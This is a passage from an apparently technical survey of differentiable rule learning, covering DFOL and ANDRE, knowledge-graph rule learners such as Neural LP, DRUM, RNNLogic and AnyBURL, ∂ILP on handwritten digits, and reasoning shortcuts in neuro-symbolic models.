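Any ordinary neural network can learn from such rows. On seven benchmarks, with tables of 60 to 1,363 columns, CILP++ was about as accurate as Aleph and faster on most of them. However, its results were harder to read. França, Garcez and Zaverucha acknowledge in a companion paper that what a learner gets from these tables has no first-order form. In the 2013 work, França and colleagues could get first-order rules only by replacing the network with a decision-tree learner.

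DFOL, described in *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022), keeps the table but uses a network whose weights translate back into rules. The table has a row for each way of replacing the variables with objects and a column for each possible body atom. Each row's label records whether the head is true.

DFOL's smallest example is pre(X,Y), which is true when Y is the number before X. With the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the possible body atoms are succ(X,Y), succ(Y,X) and pre(Y,X). DFOL tries 1 and 2 for X and 0 and 1 for Y, which gives a table with four rows and a column for each atom. Only succ(Y,X) is true in the two positive rows, and no atom is true in the two negative rows. DFOL then deletes every row and column without a true entry. This leaves only the column for succ(Y,X), so the correct rule is the only one left to learn when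 training begins.

On larger problems, the network learns a matrix in which each row represents a rule and its entries should add up to 1. For the rule p(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), p(Z,Y), the two body atoms each have a weight of ½ and all other atoms have 0. The weighted sum of a row of data is then 1 if both atoms are true and ½ if only one is, so a threshold at 1 works as "and". To get a usable gradient, DFOL replaces the sharp threshold with a steep sigmoid.

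DFOL adds five terms to the prediction loss. One keeps the row sums at 1. Two others require that every variable in the head appear in the body and that no extra variable appear exactly once, since such a variable would connect nothing. The last two discourage rules that resemble one another or rules already found. After training, DFOL reads each matrix row at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and collects all the resulting rules. It then checks them against the data and keeps a rule only if the head is true often enough when the body is true. On small tasks, the head must always be true when the body is.

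Gao and colleagues report that DFOL solves 20 of 22 classical tasks and runs out of memory on the other two. The programs they print do not bear this out. For Fizz, DFOL learned:

    fizz(X) ← zero(X)
    fizz(X) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Y,Z), fizz(Y)
    fizz(X) ← succ(Z,X), succ(Z,Y), fizz(Y)

Two numbers with the same successor or the same predecessor are the same number. The second and third rules therefore mean only that X is a Fizz number if X is a Fizz number, so forward chaining derives only 0. The Buzz program has the same fault. The "even" program classifies a number as even when the number two above it is even, so it also derives only 0, and the program for odd numbers derives only 1.

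Such rules survive because the table has a column for fizz(Y), which DFOL fills in from the labelled examples. A circular rule whose conclusion is already in the table is never wrong, so it passes the final check. In ∂ILP, the target predicate starts out false everywhere, so a circular rule derives nothing on its own. The scoring also hides the problem, because Gao and colleagues define accuracy as the share of positive test examples that the program covers. The "even" program can cover even(10) only if even(12) is supplied as a fact. The table also has no column for an invented predicate, because the data do not contain its values.

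*A differentiable first-order rule learner for inductive logic programming (Abstract Reprint)* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor system, DFORL, as needing only the number of variables from the user, a much weaker language bias than ∂ILP's templates. However, *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) points out that DFORL builds its table in a non-differentiable step, so the error signal cannot pass through it to an image classifier. That paper's system, γILP, and the related NeurRL, from *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2026), adapt the same network to raw data.

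### Why long products are a problem

Weighting atoms separately allows long rule bodies, but multiplying their atoms' truth values then causes problems that hardly matter with ∂ILP's two atoms. Ten atoms at 0.9 have a product of about 0.35, although each is very likely true, while their minimum is 0.9. The gradient also shrinks. If the ten atoms are at 0.5, as they might be early in training, the slope of the product with respect to each is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. The logarithm in the loss compensates for this only when a single product determines the prediction.

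A result of 0.35 is correct if the ten values are the probabilities of independent events, since it is then the chance that all ten happen. The minimum is better if each value measures how clearly an atom passes some cut-off, because the body then holds whenever its weakest atom does. The better operator therefore depends on what the values mean, which matters for judging the experiments on ANDRE.

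### Include, negate or leave out

ANDRE, the system by Sharifi and colleagues that replaces the fixed operators, sides with the minimum. For each possible body atom, it learns three probabilities that add up to 1: p₁ for including the atom, p₂ for including its negation and p₃ for leaving it out. With m atoms, 3m weights cover 3ᵐ possible bodies. If the atom's value is b, its contribution to the rule is

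    B = 1 − (1 − p₁·b) · (1 − p₂·(1 − b)) · (1 − p₃)

This is the probabilistic sum of the three weighted options. The contribution is b when p₁ reaches 1. When p₃ reaches 1, the contribution is 1, which should not affect a conjunction. When all three weights are ⅓, atoms with values 0.9 and 0.1 both contribute 0.55, so neither has an advantage at the start.

ANDRE then combines the contributions with a softmin, a weighted average that favours the smallest values:

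    softmin(B) = sum over j of  w_j · B_j,
    where  w_j = exp(−β·B_j) / (sum over k of exp(−β·B_k))

Sharifi and colleagues set the softmin's β to 20. Ten contributions of 0.9 then give 0.9, and if one of them drops to 0.1, the result is almost exactly 0.1. A sigmoid centred on 0.5 then pushes the result towards 0 or 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.98. The product of ten contributions of 0.9 is 0.35, which the same sigmoid would turn into 0.18, so the two operators would give opposite answers. A matching softmax, which favours the largest values, combines the rules. The softmin also gives weak atoms a larger gradient than the product does, because with ten equal contributions each slope is 0.1 whatever their level.

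The softmin is not a t-norm, though, because making an atom truer can make the conjunction slightly less true. For 0.5 and 0.6 it gives 0.512, but for 0.5 and 0.9 it gives 0.500. Both values are close to the true minimum of 0.5, but the slope between them has the wrong sign. The proof that the softmax approximates the maximum better than the probabilistic sum does also wrongly assumes that the probabilistic sum falls below the maximum. For 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 0.75. The conclusion still holds if one compares absolute errors.

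### What ANDRE's experiments establish

ANDRE and DFORL both solved all ten classical tasks in Sharifi and colleagues' comparison. These tasks offered few choices, since the lists of possible body atoms had between one and eight entries, and the single entry for the predecessor task was the answer. Still, ANDRE's rules for "even" are better than DFOL's, because one of them makes a number even if the number two *below* it is even. Together with the zero rule, it covers every even number.

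The more demanding tests use synthetic data with values between 0 and 1. Across three target programs of increasing complexity, ANDRE's average test accuracy was 0.92. It fell to 0.76 when Sharifi and colleagues replaced the softmin and softmax with product-based operators and changed nothing else. That is a large effect, but the way the data are labelled suits the softmin. In the labelling example they give, an atom counts as true if its value is above 0.5, and the body is true if all its atoms are. This is the same as checking whether the minimum is above 0.5, and ANDRE computes almost exactly that minimum. Two atoms at 0.6 would make the label true, even though their product is 0.36. The experiment shows that products suit this kind of data badly. Testing whether the softmin does badly on data that suit products would require labels drawn from independent probabilities.

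Sharifi and colleagues tested robustness to noise by flipping between 5 and 45 per cent of the labels. The 14 test settings covered only three target programs at different noise levels. ANDRE recovered the true rules in nine settings, and DFORL in one. ANDRE succeeded with up to 25 per cent noise on the two simpler programs and up to 15 per cent on the most complex. None of these programs contains a variable, so the result concerns propositional rules.

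Sharifi and colleagues blame DFORL's failure on product-based operators. But these systems use products only to combine rules. They compute "and" as a weighted sum with a threshold at 1, so two atoms at 0.8 give a weighted sum of 0.8 and miss the threshold. That seems a likelier cause, and it would hurt DFORL on uncertain inputs even with perfect labels. Even on the noise-free synthetic data, DFORL's accuracy was only 0.70 to 0.85. Gao and colleagues had earlier reported that DFOL kept perfect accuracy on six small tasks with 90 to 95 per cent of the labels wrong. It is hard to accept this as evidence of robustness, because labels that are 95 per cent wrong fit the opposite relation far better than the true one.

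On real data, ANDRE's accuracy can be high while its rules explain little. For a dataset of Alzheimer's drugs, where it scored 97 per cent, the best single rule was

    great_ne(X1,X2) ← not great_ne(X2,X1)

This rule compares two drugs by looking up the answer for the same pair in reverse order. It is right 92 per cent of the time, but it can't help a chemist compare two new drugs, because the reverse answer isn't known either. Eight of the other nine printed rules have different bodies but the same accuracy, 76 per cent, probably because their bodies are almost never true and so each rule predicts "false" for nearly every pair.

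Doing without templates also requires more machinery. ANDRE adds five loss terms to the cross-entropy loss:

- an entropy term that pushes each atom towards a single option;
- a similarity term that keeps the rules different from one another;
- a term that requires every head variable to appear in the body;
- a term that penalises an extra variable for appearing only once;
- an optional term that pushes the number of times each variable appears towards a whole number.

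The relative weights of these terms change on a schedule during training, so that the data shape a rule before the constraints on its form take full effect. ANDRE also restarts three times for each rule and tries different numbers of rules. The terms for variables partly replace a template. They act as preferences that training may violate instead of a fixed list, though someone still has to set their strengths.

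Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge three limits of ANDRE. Its design suits shallow rules and may struggle with deeply nested ones. Extracting a rule depends on a threshold, because ANDRE drops any atom whose three probabilities are too evenly spread. They raise this threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 for noisy data. ANDRE also relies on propositionalisation, which may lose relational structure and produces very large tables. For UW-CSE, 2,675 facts become about 4.3 million rows.

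## How are rules learned from large knowledge graphs?

A knowledge graph is a large collection of facts of the form relation(entity, entity), such as lives(Bob, London). Each fact is a ground atom whose predicate takes two arguments. Even the largest knowledge graphs leave out many true facts, and researchers learn rules from them mainly to infer the missing ones.

Systems are usually tested on two graphs, FB15k-237 and WN18RR. FB15k-237 comes from Freebase, a database of general knowledge about subjects such as people, films and places. It has 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training facts. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and has 40,943 entities, 11 relations and 86,835 training facts. Both are harder versions of older datasets, FB15k and WN18, on which a system could score well just by reversing training facts.

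On large knowledge graphs, the main obstacle is the number of groundings. A rule with three variables has about 3 trillion groundings on FB15k-237, far too many for ∂ILP's lookup table. Most of the systems described here avoid this problem by learning only chain-shaped rules, which they can apply without listing the groundings.

### Link prediction and its measures

A link-prediction query is a fact with one entity missing, such as bornIn(Einstein, ?). The system ranks the graph's entities as possible answers. Researchers hold back some true facts for testing and turn each into two queries, one with the first entity missing and one with the second. The standard procedure removes any other answers known to be correct before computing the rank of the held-back entity, so ranking them above it does not lower the system's score.

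Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) define the two usual measures in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct answer. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer is in the top k. If the correct answers to three queries come 1st, 4th and 20th, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43, Hits@1 is 33 per cent and Hits@10 is 67 per cent. MRR depends mostly on the top few places. Moving an answer from second to first adds 0.5 to that query's reciprocal rank, while moving it from 20th to 10th adds only 0.05.

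The task differs from the ILP problem defined earlier. A knowledge graph contains no negative examples, and a fact missing from it may well be true. The rules may have exceptions, as in most ILP systems, but each rule also has a weight, often called its confidence.

### Following a chain by multiplying matrices

In a chain rule, each body atom starts where the previous one ended:

    r(X,Y) ← r1(X,Z1), r2(Z1,Z2), r3(Z2,Y)

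A small family shows how to apply such a rule. Ann is a parent of Bea, and Bea is a parent of Cal. The relation *parent* becomes a matrix with a 1 wherever the person in the row is a parent of the person in the column:

            Ann  Bea  Cal
    Ann      0    1    0
    Bea      0    0    1
    Cal      0    0    0

The rule grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y) answers the query grandparent(Ann, ?) in two multiplications. The starting vector has a 1 for Ann and 0 for everyone else, and each multiplication follows one *parent* link:

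    (1, 0, 0) × parent = (0, 1, 0)    Bea
    (0, 1, 0) × parent = (0, 0, 1)    Cal

The answer is Cal. The result is a count of paths, so it can be greater than 1. With the rule hobby(X,Y) ← friend(X,Z), hobby(Z,Y), someone with three friends who ski gets a score of 3 for skiing. ∂ILP would take the maximum over the three friends and give a score of 1.

This method takes little computation because the matrices are sparse: nearly all their entries are 0, and the computer stores only the others. Each relation in FB15k-237 has a matrix of 211 million entries, and on average only about 1,150 of them are not 0. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix takes at most one small operation per stored fact. Researchers usually add a reversed copy of every relation, such as *child* for *parent*, so that chains can run in either direction.

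### Neural LP: a mixture of relations at each step

Finding the right chains is harder than applying them. FB15k-237 has 474 relations, counting reversed copies. For each head relation, these form 224,676 possible chains of two atoms and about 106 million of three. Giving each chain its own weight would require far more weights than the data could determine.

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, instead weight the relations at each step. Their system, Neural LP, replaces the single matrix in each multiplication with a weighted mixture of all of them:

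    (sum over k of a1,k · M_k) × (sum over k of a2,k · M_k)

Here M_k is the matrix for relation k, and a1,k and a2,k are its weights at steps 1 and 2. The weights at each step, which Yang and colleagues call attention, are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives every two-atom chain, weighted by the product of its two attention weights, so 948 numbers determine the weights of all 224,676 chains.

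In the family example, suppose the attention is 0.9 on *parent* and 0.1 on *sibling* at both steps, and nobody has a sibling. For the query grandparent(Ann, ?), Cal then gets a score of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Training maximises the logarithm of the correct answer's score, which moves attention from *sibling* to *parent*.

A recurrent network, called the controller, reads the query relation and produces the attention for each step in turn. It also produces weights over the results of earlier steps, which lets Neural LP mix chains of different lengths. To print the rules, a program traces each chain through the steps and multiplies the attentions along it. One rule that Neural LP learned from FB15k-237 is

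    marriage_location(X,Y) ← nationality(X,Z), contains(Z,Y)

In words, people marry somewhere in the country of their nationality. This is a reasonable guess, but it applies to every place in that country.

The training objective does little to discourage such broad rules. It rewards a high score for the correct answer regardless of the other entities' scores, so a chain that reaches a thousand wrong answers along with the right one gets the same reward as a chain that reaches only the right one. Yang and colleagues sometimes scale the result of each step to a fixed length, which would reduce the broad chain's reward.

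Neural LP's clearest advantage is that its rules do not mention particular entities, so they also apply to new ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing from the training queries every entity that appears in the test queries. They compared Neural LP with TransE, an embedding model. Embedding models learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and relation and score a fact by applying a formula to its vectors, so they have no trained vector for an entity that was absent from training. On FB15k-237, Hits@10 was 0.5 per cent for TransE and 28 per cent for Neural LP, which scored 36 per cent in the ordinary test.

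### DRUM: weighting whole chains better

Because Neural LP's attention belongs to steps, it can't favour two chains without also favouring combinations of them. Suppose that the two correct rules for *uncle* are

    uncle(X,Y) ← brother(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)
    uncle(X,Y) ← husband(X,Z), aunt(Z,Y)

To use both equally, the attention must be 0.5 on *brother* and 0.5 on *husband* at the first step, and 0.5 on *parent* and 0.5 on *aunt* at the second. The chains then have these weights:

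| | parent | aunt |
|---|---|---|
| brother | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| husband | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The chain "husband of Y's parent" usually leads to Y's father, yet it gets the same weight as the correct chains. The chain "brother of Y's aunt" also gets that weight, though it may lead to the father too.

*DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. If a product of mixtures gives weight to two chains of equal length, it also gives weight to a series of chains linking them, each differing from the next in one atom. Every chain in the series has at least as much weight as the lower-weighted of the original two. Two correct three-atom chains with no atoms in common therefore cause at least two other chains to receive weight. In Neural LP, the result applies to chains of the maximum length.

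In the language of linear algebra, the table above has rank one, because its rows are multiples of one another. The table we want has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which takes rank two. DRUM therefore adds up L separate products, each with its own attentions:

    sum over j = 1 to L of  [ product over steps i of ( sum over k of a_j,i,k · M_k ) ]

With L = 2, one product can represent "brother of a parent" and the other "husband of an aunt". Sadeghian and colleagues show that L never needs to exceed the number of rules. They also include a relation that links every entity to itself, so a three-step product can represent shorter chains. The same recurrent networks produce the attentions for all head relations and process each chain in both directions. What DRUM learns from one head relation about which relations can follow one another therefore also applies to the others.

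On a dataset of family relationships, with chains of up to three atoms, DRUM with L = 4 reached an MRR of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for Neural LP. Neural LP's second-ranked rule for *son* implied that every brother is a son, apparently because its best rule also uses *brother*. Two computer science students, who did not know which system had produced each list, counted the rules before the first error. DRUM had five and Neural LP two for *father*, ten and three for *sister*, and six each for *uncle*.

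Even DRUM's best rules can be only approximately correct. Its top rule for *son* is, in effect, that A is a son of C if A is a nephew of B and B is a brother of C, but C could be another uncle or an aunt of A. DRUM also needs as many products as there are unrelated rules to guarantee that it keeps them separate, but Sadeghian and colleagues used only three for the large graphs.

### Neural Theorem Provers: matching similar symbols

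Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, start from the query and work backwards. Their Neural Theorem Provers use backward chaining, which looks for a rule whose head matches the query and then tries to prove each atom in the body. An ordinary logic interpreter requires the symbols to match exactly. Neural Theorem Provers give every symbol a vector and score a match by

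    similarity = exp(−distance between the two vectors)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Suppose the query is grandpaOf(Abe, Bart) and the closest rule is grandfatherOf(X,Y) ← fatherOf(X,Z), parentOf(Z,Y). If the vectors for *grandpaOf* and *grandfatherOf* are 0.1 apart, the rule's head matches the query with a score of 0.90. The facts fatherOf(Abe, Homer) and parentOf(Homer, Bart) match the body exactly. A proof's score is that of its weakest match, here 0.90, and the query's score is that of its best proof.

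To learn rules, a person supplies a template such as r(X,Y) ← s(X,Z), t(Z,Y), in which r, s and t are unnamed predicates with trainable vectors. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until known facts become provable and randomly altered facts do not. During training, the system hides each fact while trying to prove it, since otherwise every fact would prove itself. Afterwards, each unnamed predicate takes the name of the known predicate with the nearest vector. On a dataset of 244 countries, this recovered the useful but not always true rule that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour, with a confidence of 0.63.

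The minimum and maximum send the whole gradient to one match in one proof, so training on proofs alone is slow. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore train the same vectors in the embedding model ComplEx at the same time. They report that the combined system beat ComplEx on three of four small datasets, but by MRR, which they give for three of the four, it was ahead only on the medical dataset UMLS, with 0.93 against 0.89.

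The more serious problem is that the number of possible proofs grows rapidly with the size of the graph. Every symbol matches every other to some degree, so the prover can rarely abandon a proof early. On FB15k-237, each atom in a two-atom body could match any of the 272,115 facts, giving 74 billion combinations for one query and one rule. On a kinship dataset with only 104 entities, Sadeghian and colleagues measured running times of more than eight hours for a Neural Theorem Prover and 1.2 minutes for DRUM. In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by following only the highest-scoring proofs.

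### RNNLogic: proposing rules before weighting them

Neural LP and DRUM search for chains and adjust their weights in a single optimisation. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *RNNLogic* that this makes training difficult, so they divide the work between two components. The generator, a recurrent network, takes the head relation and produces chains one relation at a time. The predictor then learns a weight for each chain and scores an answer by adding the weights of all the paths that lead to it.

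RNNLogic trains its two components in alternation. The generator proposes a set of rules, and the predictor learns to answer queries with them. RNNLogic then picks the rules that gave the correct answer a higher score than the other candidates, also considering how probable each rule was under the generator, and trains the generator to produce more rules like those. Gradients adjust both networks, but no gradient runs from the answer back through the choice of rules. When Qu and colleagues instead trained the generator with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the MRR on the kinship dataset fell from 0.639 to 0.312.

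### AnyBURL: sampling and counting

Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2019), in *Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, introduced AnyBURL, which uses no gradients. It picks a known fact, takes a random walk through the graph from one of its entities, and turns the path into a rule. If Ed speaks Dutch, lives in the Netherlands, and Dutch is the language of the Netherlands, replacing the entities with variables gives

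    speaks(X,Y) ← lives(X,Z), language(Z,Y)

AnyBURL then estimates how often the rule is right. If the body holds for 50 person-language pairs, and the graph contains the matching *speaks* fact for 40 of them, the rule's confidence is 0.8. In practice, AnyBURL checks a random sample of pairs instead of all of them. An answer's score is the highest confidence among the rules that derive it. AnyBURL finds more rules the longer it runs, and a user can stop it at any time.

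AnyBURL also learns rules about particular entities, such as speaks(X, German) ← lives(X, Germany), which Neural LP and DRUM cannot express. These rules help when the graph doesn't list a country's official language, or when a general rule is more reliable for some countries than for others.

A later version, described in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues, 2020), requires different variables in a rule to stand for different entities. This blocks circular rules like those that spoiled DFOL's programs for Fizz and Buzz. In the rule h(X,Y) ← b(X,A), b(B,A), h(B,Y), if B is the same as X, the body includes the conclusion, so the rule looks more accurate than it is. On WN18, 2,004 rules had a confidence of at least 0.5 and at least 100 correct predictions without the requirement. Only about 215 of them stayed near or above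 those thresholds with it, and Hits@1 rose from 74 to 94 per cent.

### How the rule learners score

Published scores for the same system can differ widely. Sadeghian and colleagues report an MRR of 0.343 for DRUM on FB15k-237, but Qu and colleagues reran it and got 0.238. Different ways of handling ties probably explain part of the gap. Many evaluations rank the correct answer at one plus the number of entities with a strictly higher score, so it ranks first if no rule applies and every entity scores 0. Qu and colleagues instead average its rank over all possible orderings of the tied entities. Chain length may also matter, since Sadeghian and colleagues report an MRR of 0.250 for DRUM with chains of at most two atoms.

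The table gives the results that Qu and colleagues report. They ran Neural LP and DRUM themselves and copied the embedding models' scores from earlier papers.

| System | Type | FB15k-237 MRR | FB15k-237 Hits@10 | WN18RR MRR | WN18RR Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | rules | 0.237 | 36.1% | 0.381 | 40.8% |
| DRUM | rules | 0.238 | 36.4% | 0.382 | 41.0% |
| RNNLogic | rules | 0.288 | 44.5% | 0.455 | 53.1% |
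| RNNLogic | rules and embeddings | 0.344 | 53.0% | 0.483 | 55.8% |
| TransE | embeddings | 0.294 | 46.5% | 0.226 | 50.1% |
| RotatE | embeddings | 0.338 | 53.3% | 0.476 | 57.1% |
| ComplEx-N3 | embeddings | 0.37 | 56% | 0.48 | 57% |

DRUM's better weighting makes almost no difference on these graphs. RNNLogic does clearly better with rules alone, but it needs entity vectors to match the stronger embedding models on FB15k-237. With those vectors, the printed rules only partly explain an answer.

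AnyBURL is missing from the table, but RotatE's scores allow a rough comparison. Meilicke and colleagues list RotatE at 0.336 and 0.475, almost the same as here, and AnyBURL at 0.345 and 0.488 or higher. The FB15k-237 figure is about 2 per cent higher because of a filter that exploits the way the dataset was built. In October 2026, Eiter and colleagues reported 0.332 and 0.496 for AnyBURL after an hour of learning. Sampling and counting therefore perform about as well as good embedding models and far better than Neural LP and DRUM. AnyBURL can also use rules about particular entities, so this doesn't show that gradient descent causes the gap.

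These systems are still the standard baselines. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, compares against Neural LP, DRUM, RNNLogic and AnyBURL. However, graph neural networks are now more accurate. *SLogic* (2025) credits one of these, NBFNet, with state-of-the-art results. NBFNet combines information from all the paths between two entities, but it does not produce explicit rules.

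AnyBURL learns far too many rules for a person to read, although each one is readable on its own. Figures from Eiter and colleagues imply about 6 million rules for FB15k-237 and 70,000 for WN18RR. On FB15k-237, keeping only the 1 per cent of rules with the most correct predictions left about 60,000 rules and lowered the MRR from 0.332 to 0.295. WN18RR is much simpler, and just 64 rules reached an MRR of 0.418. Keeping the rules with the highest confidence works badly, because many of them are nearly always right but almost never apply.

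### The price of using chains

Matrix products let gradient descent learn rules from hundreds of thousands of facts, a scale ∂ILP could not handle. The tradeoff is that Neural LP, DRUM and RNNLogic learn almost only chain rules. The chain is a strict template, fixed in advance for every rule, although Sharifi and colleagues class Neural LP among the methods that need no rule templates.

A chain follows one route from X to Y, so it can't require two routes at once. For example, full siblings share a mother and a father. One chain can find people with the same mother and another can find people with the same father, but no single chain can require both. Adding the two chains' scores ranks full siblings above half-siblings, but half-siblings still get part of the score.

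These three systems also do not invent predicates or handle relations with three arguments. A chain may contain the head relation, as in the rule that a film's producer also produced its sequel. But the systems look up that relation only among the known facts, not among their own conclusions, so they could not learn the recursive program for "even". Neural Theorem Provers allow other rule shapes and can use one rule's conclusion to prove another's body, but Rocktäschel and Riedel forbid using the same rule twice in a proof to prevent loops.

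## Can a system learn to see and to reason at the same time?

The facts in a knowledge graph are already symbols, but a system that learns rules from pictures must also work out which symbol each picture stands for, a problem called symbol grounding. Labeling the pictures by hand largely removes this problem, but the system then learns only the reasoning part of the task. Without labels, the system can match pictures to the wrong symbols and still get every answer right.

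### ∂ILP on handwritten digits

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a classifier, which was right 98 per cent of the time, and froze it. For each picture, the classifier outputs a probability for every digit, and these probabilities become the starting values of atoms such as image(2). They designed this mapping by hand, using the knowledge that each picture shows exactly one digit. ∂ILP then adds the usual facts about *zero* and *succ* and learns rules as before.

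In one of the harder tasks, the system receives two pictures and must predict whether the left number is less than the right one. ∂ILP found this program:

    target()   ← image2(X), pred1(X)
    pred1(X)   ← image1(Y), pred2(Y,X)
    pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Y)
    pred2(X,Y) ← pred2(Z,Y), pred2(X,Z)

The atoms image1(Y) and image2(X) hold the left and right digits, and *pred2* is the less-than relation. Some runs ended with correct programs that are much harder to follow. One starts at the left number, counts up by one at a time, and checks whether it reaches the right number.

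Evans and Grefenstette then removed some pairs of numbers from the training data. When they held out (2,4), for example, no training example had a 2 on the left and a 4 on the right. ∂ILP still performed well with 70 per cent of the pairs missing, although some random starts failed whatever the data. An ordinary neural network that received the same classifier outputs did steadily worse as more pairs were removed. However, ∂ILP had the *succ* facts, which put the digits in order, while the ordinary network had to infer that order from the pairs. The experiment shows that a learned rule can extend to new combinations of familiar digits, but it doesn't test whether the system can learn to recognise the digits.

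A second series of experiments came closer to learning to see and reason at the same time. Evans and Grefenstette dropped the hand-made mapping, took the last hidden layer of the trained classifier, and let ∂ILP learn a new layer that assigns each picture to a symbol. When the task was to recognise zero, the new layer assigned pictures of 0 correctly and spread the others over many symbols, since the task did not require telling them apart. It assigned a picture of the digit n to the symbol 9 − n when the task was to learn the predecessor relation.

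That reversed mapping solves the task perfectly. A picture of 4 followed by a picture of 3, for instance, is a correct example because 3 comes just before 4. The system maps these pictures to the symbols 5 and 6, and succ(5,6) is a known fact. The rule "the second number is the successor of the first" therefore gives the right answer for every pair, even though in correct examples the second pictured number is one less than the first. Someone who read only the printed rule would think the system had learned to count upwards.

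### Right answers from wrong concepts

Researchers call such results reasoning shortcuts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study systems in which a network assigns concepts, such as digits, to raw inputs, and known rules then turn the concepts into a label. They define a reasoning shortcut as an assignment that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

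A small case shows how this happens. Suppose that a network classifies single digits, a fixed rule adds the two results, and the training data contain only three kinds of pair:

| Left | Right | Label (sum) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |

If the network classifies 0 as some number t, it must classify 6 as 6 − t, 2 as 2 + t and 8 as 8 − t to fit the labels. Any whole number t from 0 to 6 fits them perfectly, which gives seven solutions, six of which are shortcuts. With t = 1, the network classifies 0, 2, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5 and 7. Its loss is already minimal, so there is no gradient to correct it, and more pictures of the same pairs won't help. The mistake appears only with a new pair such as (0,2), for which the system answers 4 instead of 2.

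Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for this count:

    sum over α of  [ 1 if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, otherwise 0 ]

Here g is a combination of true concepts, α(g) is the combination the network assigns to it, and β is the rule that gives the label. The formula assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. The correct assignment always adds 1 to the count, and each shortcut adds another 1.

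The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations in the data, the loss and the design of the network, and changing any of these can remove shortcuts. In the example, adding the pair (0,0) with the label 0 forces 2t to be 0. Requiring the product as well as the sum also works, because the pair (0,6) then allows only t = 0 or 6 and the pair (2,6) allows only t = 0 or 4, leaving only t = 0. A single labelled picture of a 0 would also force t to be 0.

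Complete data are not always enough, though. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, and red lights for pedestrians, will still stop whenever it should, even if the training data include every combination of the two. Marconato and colleagues point out that if someone reused its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that shortcuts are possible whenever the rules let the correct label follow from incorrect concepts.

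### How well the remedies work

Marconato and colleagues tested three methods of training a network with known rules. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each label from the network's outputs, while Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise outputs that break the rules. On digit addition with every combination in the training data, between 83 and 100 per cent of the well-trained models had learned a shortcut. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a network labels every pair of digits that sums to 10 as (8,2) without learning to tell digits apart. A network can do this only if it processes both pictures together. When Marconato and colleagues made the models process each picture separately, none learned a shortcut.

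Processing each digit separately was not enough when the data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. Marconato and colleagues measured the results by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss scored 85 to 99 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits. No single remedy worked reliably. The best combination for DeepProbLog raised its digit score to 96 by adding labels for some of the digits, a penalty that spreads predictions over all the digits, and a penalty for concepts from which a second network can't redraw the picture. The same combination reached 98.5 with Logic Tensor Networks but only 47 with Semantic Loss. In a separate test, training on sums and products together brought all three methods to at least 98, whereas training on sums alone left them near zero.

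Real driving scenes were harder. The rules for these scenes connect 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, to four actions. DeepProbLog scored 71 on the actions but only 39 on the concepts. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to 60 but lowered the action score slightly, to 68.

All of this assumes the rules are known. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that learn the rules too. For a version of the task with only a few digits, where the label is whether the sum is odd, it counts 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the rule is learned.

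In one example, the training data omits all pairs with an even digit on the left and an odd digit on the right. A system can then replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, and subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answer for every pair in the training data but −1 for the missing kind. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained a network on such data, it scored 0.99 (out of 1) on familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on the missing kind. Labelling every digit raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40. That score reached 0.97 when they also trained the rule part directly on the true digits.

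A system that learns its own rules can still avoid shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues found that most of the systems they tested learned both the digits and addition well when the task was to predict the sum itself and no kind of pair was missing. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that if their count of shortcuts for a task is zero, any system that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and rules.

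Under their definition, ∂ILP's reversed digits would not be a shortcut. A system may rename its concepts as long as the learned rule undoes the renaming, which ∂ILP's rule does by using *succ* in the opposite direction. This definition makes sense if the concepts are anonymous and a person will work out their meaning later. But ∂ILP's symbols already have names, so the printed rule misleads the reader, and the digit classifier would fail in a task such as addition.

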